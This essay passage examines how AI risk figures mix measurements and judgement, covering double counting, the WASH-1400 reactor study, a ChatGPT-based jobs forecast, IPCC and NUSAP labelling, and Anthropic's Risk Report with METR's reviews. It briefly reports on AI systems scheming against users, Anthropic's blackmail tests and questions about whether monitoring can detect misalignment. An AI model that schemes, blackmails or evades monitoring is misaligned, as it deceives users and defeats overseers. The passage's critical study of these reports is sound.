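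Some of the pairings between benchmarks and factors are also weakly justified. In the model, the chance that a victim pays depends on Cybench scores, because Cybench includes encryption puzzles and good encryption might give the criminals more leverage. The experts doubted this, pointing out that payment often depends on company policy and that being better at hacking doesn't necessarily make an AI system better at negotiating.

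The best evidence for the link between benchmark scores and uplift would come from trials that give some teams AI and others none, and compare how often they break into realistic practice networks. Murray and colleagues would welcome such trials but note that they are expensive, that nobody can run a realistic one with a state's spies, and that they only cover existing AI systems. Even a few trials would help by showing whether benchmark scores predict uplift at all. If they do, experts could adjust a measured relationship instead of estimating one from scratch in fifteen minutes.

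### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an official gives a 5% probability to the claim that AI will cause a major cyber disaster within ten years. The official then reads two reports, each of which favours the claim 4 to 1, meaning that it would be four times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4:

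1/19 × 4 × 4 = 16/19

This is a probability of 16/35, or about 46%. If the second report only repeats the first, it adds nothing, so the odds are 4/19 and the probability is about 17%. If the second report shares some of its sources with the first, it might favour the claim only 2 to 1 once we know about the first, which gives a probability of about 30%.

The error can be larger when one of the sources is an expert who has read the others. Suppose an expert also starts at 5%, reads a report on rising incidents and a projection of AI's abilities, treats them as independent evidence of the same strength, and arrives at 46%. An analyst then lists the report, the projection and the expert as three pieces of evidence. If the analyst starts from the expert's 46% and applies the other two again, the odds become 16/19 × 16 and the probability rises to 93%, even though there is no new evidence.

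The same mistake can make a risk look negligible. If the two reports had each favoured the opposite conclusion 4 to 1, the expert's estimate would have fallen from 5% to about 0.3%. An analyst who then applied the reports again would get about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

To avoid counting the same reports twice, an analyst can use the expert's figure alone, or ask the expert how strongly each report bears on the claim and do the updating separately. Either way, the analyst has to ask what the expert had already read, and few surveys of AI risk do that in enough detail.

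The ransomware model avoids double counting in two places. Its experts saw the baseline values and replaced them with new ones, so the calculation doesn't count the baseline evidence twice. The researchers also didn't include password theft as a separate step, because another step already covered it. They were less careful about estimates that share a source. Sophos surveys supply the share of attacks that exploit software flaws, the size of ransoms and the cost of recovery. If the organisations that answer Sophos tend to have suffered unusually bad attacks, the estimates of both costs will be too high, and giving each its own margin of error doesn't capture this shared bias.

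### When the argument is wrong

A calculation can have good inputs and still be wrong because of a mistaken theory, a missing factor or a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which grew out of the debate over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

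P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a careful calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would therefore bring the total down only to about 10 in a million. Someone who wants a lower figure has to make the argument more reliable, for example by having a second team check it with a different method.

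The 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are both judgements, so most of the final figure comes from expert judgement, even though it began as a calculation. This is a problem for anyone trying to show that an AI system is extremely safe. It matters less when the calculated risk is high. If the calculated risk is 20%, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1%, the total is still about 18%.

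The ransomware model has no allowance of this kind. Its simulated range reflects doubt about the inputs but not about the model's structure. The model assumes that criminals can get around every safeguard on an AI system and that defenders don't respond with new defences, which biases the estimate upward. Other features bias it downward. The model includes no new types of attack, and Murray and colleagues concede that their experts may not have allowed enough for rare, enormous losses.

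Allowing for the chance that a risk model is badly wrong could raise or lower the overall estimate. Suppose the model gives an expected loss of $250 million and has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the true figure in that case is $50 million, because defenders adapt, the overall estimate is $210 million. If it is $2 billion, because criminals find a new and much more damaging method, the overall estimate is $600 million.

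Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine computed probabilities with fixed requirements meant to rule out unacceptable events. They would like the same for AI, but engineers can rarely guarantee what a modern AI system won't do, because nobody designs it part by part.

### Parts that can be checked

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues defend putting numbers on so many guesses by arguing, much as Hickman does, that numbers let people see where they disagree and give them something to check. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual figures show no change, the modellers know they need to review the model.

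The ransomware model largely bears this out. Because its authors published every step, a reader can find where the LockBit figures switch from counting groups to counting people, replace 350 with 33, and see how the estimate changes. The pilot study likewise narrowed a vague dispute about AI and hackers to the question of whether skill at solving puzzles carries over to real networks.

Checking the output is harder than checking the parts. In the surveys behind the damage figures, the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. Swings of that size could easily hide the 2.5-fold increase that the products for 2025 imply. It would also be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to AI. The tenfold change in the modellers' example would stand out, but most of the predictions that matter for decisions are of smaller changes.

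This defence also works only for harms that happen often enough to provide regular data. Ransomware attacks produce new data every month, but a model of AI-assisted attacks on a national power grid may go decades without an event to test it against, and by then the AI systems it covers will be out of date.

### Events that are not in the model

A more basic objection is that the worst events may not appear in the model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that assigning probabilities requires a list of events, and that nobody can write the full list for advanced AI. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. We learn nothing about the third group by estimating probabilities for the first two more precisely.

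They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. SaferAI's choice of scenarios is open to this criticism. When Murray and colleagues selected their nine, they favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed ones that seemed unrealistic. This made sense for a first attempt, since there is data on common attacks. But the selection left out dangers beyond familiar kinds of cybercrime, so the nine models can't be used to show that AI poses no such dangers.

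A single omission can outweigh everything a model includes. If an unlisted attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, it adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss, about ten times the ransomware baseline. The possibility of such omissions is a reason not to treat a model's total as an upper limit, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is high, because anybody can invent a trillion-dollar disaster and assign it a small probability.

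Carpenter and colleagues propose to reduce the number of disasters nobody has imagined by writing detailed stories of possible ones and giving them to insurance underwriters, who have experience pricing rare losses. The underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each disaster. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. The writers and underwriters should be different people, so that nobody has to judge the likelihood of a story they wrote.

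Such models have a partial precedent in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. No such attack had happened, but the details were precise enough for insurers to look up which buildings and workers they covered.

However, the programme mainly asked for losses, and probabilities are much harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner and time is practically zero. An underwriter needs to estimate the chance of any broadly similar attack, and people may disagree about what counts as similar. If two stories overlap, adding their probabilities also counts some events twice. Carpenter and colleagues hope that detail will temper fear by exposing implausible steps. But it may increase fear, because people often judge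 a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it (the conjunction fallacy).

The underwriters' answers would still be expert probabilities, with the usual problems of having no track record. The stories could nevertheless improve a model like SaferAI's by adding scenarios that past data would never suggest. They can't show how many scenarios are still missing, because a hundred stories might cover nearly all of the danger or hardly any of it.

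## How projections gain credibility from measurements beside them

People who build risk models often warn that their totals are rough. Readers can easily miss those warnings when a total appears next to measurements, because they may assume that all the numbers are equally reliable. Writers encourage this assumption when they draw measured and computed values on one chart without marking the difference, mix counts and forecasts in one list, give exact digits for a guess, or drop qualifiers when repeating a figure.

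### Computed accidents beside real ones

A chart can run a single line through past measurements and on into the future. The AI 2027 project's most widely shared graph did this with METR's data, which made a rough sketch of the forecast look like a continuation of the measurements. Computed values can also gain credibility from measurements beside them even when they are drawn as a separate line. The best-documented case is about fifty years old, and its projection was reassuring.

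The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, estimated how likely accidents at American nuclear power plants were to harm the public. No American commercial plant had yet had an accident that released significant radioactivity, so the team worked out which sequences of failures could melt a reactor's core and estimated how likely they were. The executive summary states that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

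Two charts in the summary nevertheless plot the computed frequency of deadly reactor accidents on the same axes as disasters with a historical record, such as air crashes and earthquakes. A table does something similar with individual risks. These are four of its rows:

| Cause of death | Recorded deaths, mostly from 1969 | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
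| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Nuclear reactor accidents (100 plants) | none given | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The last row describes 100 plants when only about 50 were operating, and its probability comes from a model. Yet apart from the missing death count, it looks like the other rows.

The notes under the charts make the computed values look even more reliable than some of the records, because they give a narrower uncertainty range for nuclear accidents that had never happened than for the worst disasters on record. The probability of a nuclear accident has an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, so the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. For the largest recorded disasters, the top is 100 times the bottom.

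The reactors' operating record was far too short to justify this. They had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. If the true rate were 1.5% per reactor per year, the chance of no meltdown in that time would still be 0.985^200, or about 5%. The record could therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1.5%, and any lower figure depended on the model.

The numbers also described different things. The charts counted only deaths soon after an accident, which left out later cancers. In the table, the 1 in 5 billion was for someone living near a reactor, while the other rows were averages for the whole country. If anything, this second mismatch made reactors look more dangerous than a national average would have.

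### What the NRC withdrew

In its press release, the NRC called the study a "realistic assessment" and repeated the 1 in 5 billion figure. After a congressman expressed misgivings, the agency set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) praised the study's general method but strongly criticised its summary and some of its calculations.

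Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement that lists the objections. The reviewers called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They said it played down the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident, which made reactors look safer relative to other risks than the study justified. They also said the study's staff had evaded some sound criticism of the draft. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error ranges were, in general, much too narrow. Lewis made the same distinction on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

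In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. But according to an NRC record of a letter from that year, the agency had not withdrawn its support for the study, WASH-1400, and in the policy statement it told staff to keep using parts of it where the data were good enough. Staff could still compare nuclear risks with others if they showed the wide uncertainty and noted how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything experience has tested.

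Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. According to an NRC history, WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant sources of risk, and the accident revived interest in its methods. The study had been more useful for explaining how accidents happen than for estimating how often they kill people. Nobody died in the accident itself, so it did not show that the study's estimate of 1 in 5 billion was too low.

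### A forecast of job losses in a list of layoffs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee wrote the report. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government catalogue and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far AI and machines could automate each task within ten years, from not at all to fully.

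The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results. They give no formula for converting scores into percentages, although the estimate depends heavily on that step. If AI could do 40% of nurses' tasks, hospitals might employ 40% fewer nurses, or they might keep them all and treat more patients.

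The ratings are a language model's judgments. Random errors would partly cancel out over 15,638 tasks, but a general tendency to overrate or underrate automation would not.

A table then lists the "Number of Jobs Replaced" in 20 occupations. The entry for fast food and counter workers is 3,310,372, or 89% of those jobs. This figure is a government job count multiplied by a percentage based on the model's ratings. If the percentage were 88 instead of 89, the result would fall by about 37,000, so the last four digits are meaningless even if every other assumption is right.

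The caption labels these figures as ChatGPT's prediction, but "jobs replaced" has the same grammatical form as the "jobs cut" later in a table of seven companies. That table's "Layoffs" column also mixes past cuts with intended ones. Amazon had laid off 27,000 people since 2022 and Walmart had cut 70,000 jobs in five years, but UPS was only planning to cut 20,000 jobs, and UnitedHealth was offering buyouts to shed at least 30,000.

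Another column quotes each company on AI or automation. The staff do not establish that these technologies caused the layoffs, though the quotations encourage readers to think so. Amazon predicts that AI will shrink its corporate workforce "in the next few years", which doesn't explain layoffs that began in 2022.

All the past and planned cuts in the column add up to about 200,000 jobs, roughly 1/500 of the projected 97 million. The cuts neither refute nor support the projection, which covers the whole economy for ten years. To use them as evidence, the staff would have to show how many of these jobs AI had replaced and how fast that number was growing.

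The Senate HELP Committee minority staff warned that no one knows exactly what will happen and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". Early coverage in Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) kept part of this warning by calling the report a "ChatGPT-based analysis". In a statement quoted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025), Sanders described the report as "finding" that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost, and feared that this was an underestimate. The statement doesn't mention that the figure rests on a chatbot's ratings. A week after publication, GlobeSt (2025), a property news site, opened its story by attributing the figure to the Senate report and naming ChatGPT only as a technology behind the change.

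All three kept the word "could", so readers knew the number described a possibility. But readers of the later versions were less likely to learn where it came from.

Exact digits can make a low risk look measured too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38%, but the middle half of their answers ran from almost zero to 1%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Someone who quotes 0.38% to show that the danger is small should also quote that range.

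### How a count became "five times as often"

Journalists also dropped qualifiers when they repeated CLTR's count of incidents reported on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected 4.9 times as many "scheming-related" incidents in the last month of their study as in the first. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, reported that AI models were "scheming" against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October".

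That wording describes scheming-related incidents as scheming, though some involved no concealment, and implies that the detected incidents were all that occurred. It also presents a count as a frequency, but the study had no denominator with which to calculate one.

The loose wording began in the study itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write at one point of a 4.9-fold rise in "scheming incidents", and they label the same 698 cases "AI misalignment incidents" in a chart title. Bordoloi, a columnist for the Indian site Sify, argues that the study persuades more through its language than its data, and that news outlets repeated that language with little thought. This criticism is partly fair, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also state that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme, a caveat that Common Dreams left out. Another outlet went further, describing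 chatbots as "getting worse at following instructions" in a headline listed by the OECD monitor.

In the Fortune article *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) combined CLTR's count with a different kind of evidence. She describes Anthropic's blackmail tests, notes that the company had not seen such behaviour in real use, and then says that CLTR found "these 'misalignments' to be widespread". The word "these" links behaviour in a staged test to posts about ordinary use, most of which describe much milder behaviour.

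Rogelberg also says the 698 cases came from analysing 180,000 transcripts. That is about 0.4%, which does not sound widespread. But CLTR's first filter had already selected those posts for signs of trouble, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that AI misbehaves in only 0.4% of conversations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", about a tenth of the real figure, which would raise the rate to nearly 4%.

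### Do graphs and exact figures persuade people?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people are strongly biased towards treating risk estimates with numbers as more valid than those without. This is plausible, but experiments on related questions have given mixed results.

In *Blinded with Science* (2016), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink gave about 60 people a short text about a new drug. About half also saw a graph that only repeated figures from the text. Of those who saw the graph, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 percentage points.

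*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), by Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen, reports four replications, with 623 people in total, that failed to reproduce the effect. Text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The graph may have slightly helped people understand the figures. The original result also calls for caution because Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data.

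Equations may impress people who rarely use them. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which included an irrelevant sentence with a meaningless equation. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but Eriksson did not find this effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

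A forecaster who writes "two to four million" instead of "3,310,372" may lose little credibility. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which a total of 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities.

None of these experiments tested whether a projection becomes more believable when it appears beside measurements. A direct test would show people the same projection with and without past data, and with and without a clear mark where the data end. The press coverage of CLTR's study shows that some writers lose track of what a number measures, but not how often this happens or whether layout causes it.

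### Why readers need both

One could object that projections and data should be presented together. A reader who learns only that time horizons will grow sevenfold next year can't tell whether that matches the recent pace. Similarly, a country choosing between nuclear power and hydroelectric dams has to compare the risks of both, even if only one kind of accident has happened.

This objection is correct, and keeping projections and measurements apart would also make projections harder to criticise. The Senate staff's table of layoffs lets a reader work out that the listed cuts are only about 1/500 of the projected losses. The NRC still allowed comparisons between computed and recorded risks after it withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The mistake is joining the two without marking where measurement stops, which a dashed line or a few words can often fix.

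Even when the difference is clear, readers should ask whether the measurements have any bearing on the projection. METR's past results bear on a projection of next year's time horizons because the projection is based on them and later results can test it. Amazon's layoffs were not used to calculate the 97 million. The number of people killed by lightning also had no effect on the reactor study's estimate of 1 in 5 billion.

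## Reporting rules that keep the kinds of numbers distinct

A dashed line on a chart can show where measurements stop, but not how good the evidence is on either side. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and environmental modellers have long had to publish numbers that mix observation with judgement, and each field has developed its own rules for labelling them.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to use separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, where "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and rates the support for a finding, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The IPCC's 2010 guidance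 says not to treat confidence as a probability.

The guidance also tells authors to be only as precise as their evidence allows. If they know only the direction of a change, they should give only the direction. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, and then a probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would count as "exceptionally unlikely" on the first scale, but the evidence behind it is so weak that an IPCC author probably shouldn't give a probability.

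Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret IPCC sentences, and they read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the problem.

Labels also can't make a badly sourced claim reliable. A 2007 IPCC report gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The date came from a conservation group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article. Until the IPCC expressed regret in 2010, the official wording made the claim look as if experts had assessed it.

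Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses similar words. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (roughly, a serious, hidden tendency to act against people's intentions in many situations) is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The report uses "unlikely" in two of the four supporting claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

A conclusion can be stronger than each of its supports if they are at least partly independent. If each of four independent findings cut the odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value, together they would cut them to 1/81 of their starting value. If all four relied on the same evidence, the odds would fall only to a third. Readers need to know how much the evidence for the four claims overlaps before they can judge whether the word "very" is justified.

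### Disclosing data and models

In 2016 a group convened by the World Health Organization published GATHER, an 18-item checklist for global health estimates, such as the number of malaria deaths in countries that record few causes of death. Authors have to define what they are estimating, for whom and over what period. They also have to list their data sources and likely biases, explain every step of the calculation, say how to get the code, and state which kinds of uncertainty they left out.

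Disclosure of this kind helps critics more than it prevents surprises. The 2017 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, which follows GATHER, attributed 25,000 deaths to eating unprocessed red meat, and the 2019 edition attributed 896,000. In a 2022 letter to *The Lancet*, Stanton and colleagues noted this 36-fold rise, pointed to a change in the assumed safest amount of red meat from about 22.5 grams a day to zero, and asked for the evidence behind it. Critics could find the assumption because the study had published it. But someone who saw only the 896,000 figure would not have guessed how much it depended on such choices.

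CONSORT, an older checklist for reporting clinical trials, has better evidence behind it. A 2012 Cochrane review of more than 16,000 trials found that reporting was more complete on most items in journals that endorsed the checklist, although many reports still had gaps. The review is evidence that checklists improve disclosure, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions.

### A number's pedigree

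Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more compact method in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. Their NUSAP notation gives each number five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range of error, the assessment is a judgement of how reliable the information is, and the pedigree describes the process that produced the number. Analysts often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on criteria such as the quality of the data and the strength of the theory.

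Three numbers from AI risk arguments might look like this in the notation:

| | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Superforecasters on extinction from AI | American jobs that AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numeral** | 320 | 0.38 | 97 |
| **Unit** | minutes of skilled human work, at 50% success | % probability by 2100 | million jobs within ten years |
| **Spread** | 170 to 729 | middle half of answers from almost 0 to 1 | none given |
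| **Assessment** | fair, but the interval treats human times as exact | poor, because nobody can check it before 2100 | very poor |
| **Pedigree** | repeated tests, with human times partly estimated | judgement, with no similar past events | a chatbot's ratings and an unpublished formula |

The bottom two rows are judgements, and another analyst might fill them in differently. But all three numbers could appear in the same newspaper article, and a reader who had seen the last row would not give them equal weight.

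Dutch officials took up these ideas after a scandal. In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Netherlands' public health and environment institute, publicly accused the institute of relying on computer models backed by too few measurements. The institute then worked with Utrecht University to develop guidance for handling uncertainty, using ideas from NUSAP. Most of the evidence that NUSAP helps comes from case studies by people who developed or adopted it.

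Pedigree scores can also cause a category error. Ecoinvent, a database for estimating the environmental impact of products, converts data-quality scores into extra statistical spread, using factors that experts originally chose by judgement. The resulting error bars look like measured variation, but part of their width reflects opinion about data quality.

### Rules for AI

Lohn proposes a smaller change. Policymakers would still ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

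The answers could show what a disagreement is about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. On Lohn's formula, both groups could have the same certainty that a catastrophe will occur, 0.0005. The sceptics' certainty that none will occur would then be 0.4995, and the concerned group's would be 0.0015. In that case, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for these certainties, so we don't know whether this is the case.

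Lohn admits that the extra answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities. The extra answers are also easy to misquote. In this example, the concerned group's plausibility for catastrophe is 1 − 0.0015, or 99.85%, which a headline could easily misreport as near-certainty. Asking for the evidence in words would avoid this problem.

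Test results have a more detailed standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote a checklist for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. Under the checklist, companies should state how many questions a test contains, exactly which model they tested, which safeguards were active, how many times they ran the test and how people performed on it. They should also say what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would disprove their conclusion.

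These details can change what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues mention that, for its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of a published test of laboratory protocols with open-ended questions. The new version may well be a better test, but comparing its scores with those from the original would be a mistake. A low score from a model with its safeguards on may be weak evidence of what the model could do if somebody got around them.

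STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test. Its effect is also unclear. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison can provide a baseline but can't show whether STREAM improved anything.

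The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, conveys the strength of evidence mainly in prose. The 2026 edition describes gaps in what researchers know about each risk instead of rating its findings on fixed scales like the IPCC's. This suits a young field, but two careful readers may disagree about how well supported a finding is.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model large-scale risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. It also asks them to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. It accepts these estimates in several formats, from ranges of probability and financial damage to a single word such as "moderate". The ranges are more informative, provided the company also states the period they cover, because a 1% risk per year is much higher than a 1% risk per decade.

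### When readers see only part of the evidence

Labels are less useful if the public sees only some of the evidence. Anthropic's August report judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. Three METR researchers read the internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

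The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the IPCC's terms, METR and Anthropic roughly agreed on the likelihood, but the internal evidence gave METR less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. A member of the public who read only "low" could not have known about METR's lower confidence.

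Companies have reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators access instead. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that a company show dangerous test details to an independent party and include that party's statement in its report. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where they still had to trust METR.

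Exact wording matters most near a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. The version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

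A difference of 0.03 means little for a quantity this uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Five rules

The following rules combine the most useful parts of these standards:

1. State the kind of each number and its target quantity, including the period and conditions. For a rate, give the denominator. If nobody knows the denominator, say so.
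2. Mark where the data end and assumptions begin. If some evidence is secret, say what sort of evidence it is and who has seen it.
3. Show how the result changes when each judged input varies.
4. Say which inputs share sources, and what the experts had already seen.
5. Never make the conclusion more precise than the weakest input allows.

These rules make it easier to notice when the inputs lack a justified link to the target quantity, but following them doesn't make an invalid combination valid.

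METR's November assessment shows why the third rule matters. Brinsa reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how difficult the test tasks are gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assessment also mentions informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The first rule keeps the 12 separate from the 1.9 because the 12 is a self-report about individual work and the 1.9 describes a trend in test scores.

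The fifth rule follows from arithmetic. Suppose a company has 2 million users, a figure that is accurate to within a factor of 1.1. Experts guess that 3 in 10,000 users suffer serious harm each year, and think they may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. The estimate is 600 people a year. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of

e^√((ln 1.1)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 3.01

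so the range is roughly 200 to 1,800. Counting the users perfectly would improve the factor only from 3.01 to 3. Multiplying an exact count of 2,041,317 users by the guess gives 612, but the last two digits mean nothing.

The rule has exceptions. A poor estimate of a small item hardly affects a large total, and the average of many independent measurements can be more precise than any one of them. "Weakest input" here means the weakest one that substantially affects the result.

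### The example paragraph rewritten

Applied to the example paragraph from the first section, the rules give something like this:

> *This is a rewritten version of the example paragraph.* The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Nobody knows how much AI use grew or what share of incidents the editors found, so the increase does not show whether AI became more dangerous to use. In a survey of about 500 organisations, 8% reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in a larger survey a year earlier. METR's tests, which mostly involve software, measure the length of task that leading AI systems complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and would grow sevenfold in another year at that pace. Other readings of the same data give fivefold to 17-fold growth, and the trend may not continue. Experts cited by the Forecasting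 Research Institute put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050, and had probably already allowed for these trends. The other figures therefore give no clear reason to put the risk above or below 2%, and do not show whether it is rising.

The original conclusion was that the true risk was "well above 2%" and "multiplying every year". The only claims that remain are that leading AI systems can do longer software tasks than before, that a database contains more incidents, and that some experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 2%.

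The claim that the risk multiplies every year also conflicts with the experts' figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Counting from the start of 2026, these imply that the average yearly risk rises modestly, from about 0.06% until the end of 2030 to about 0.085% over the next twenty years. If the yearly risk doubled every year and the total still came to 0.3% by 2030, catastrophe would be almost certain by the early 2040s.

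Sevenfold growth in time horizons may still be a good reason to worry, but the writer has to explain why. For example, the experts might have given their 2% before METR's November findings on the speed of research at Anthropic. If those findings surprised them, they might now give a higher figure. The writer could then argue for raising the 2%, and would have to say by roughly how much and why.

The rewritten figures also need some care, because many people overstate how precise these measurements are, according to a note METR published in January 2026 by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors. A writer with room for only one qualifier should probably keep "in METR's tests", because without it readers may think AI can do seven times as much of any job.

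### What the rules cost

The rewritten paragraph is about twice as long as the original, and most readers won't study every qualifier. But much of the length comes from explaining why some figures don't support the conclusion. A writer who doesn't have to include those figures can follow the rules in one sentence: "AI systems are completing longer software tasks each year, and some experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%."

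People who quote a number are more likely to keep its qualifier if it is part of the noun phrase. "Recorded incidents" is harder to misquote than "incidents" followed two paragraphs later by a warning about how the database finds them. "Projected job losses" is safer than "jobs replaced" with an explanatory caption. Good wording won't stop careless reporting, but it can make the result less misleading.

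Decision-makers often want a single number, and sometimes they need one, as an insurer does to set a premium. But many decisions don't depend on the exact value. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 million a year, and estimates of the damage it would prevent run from $20 million to $200 million. The safeguard is worth buying at either end of the range, so nobody has to settle on a figure. If it cost $100 million, the decision would depend on where in the range the true value lies, and an adviser who reported only the middle would hide that.

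Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures such as British unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

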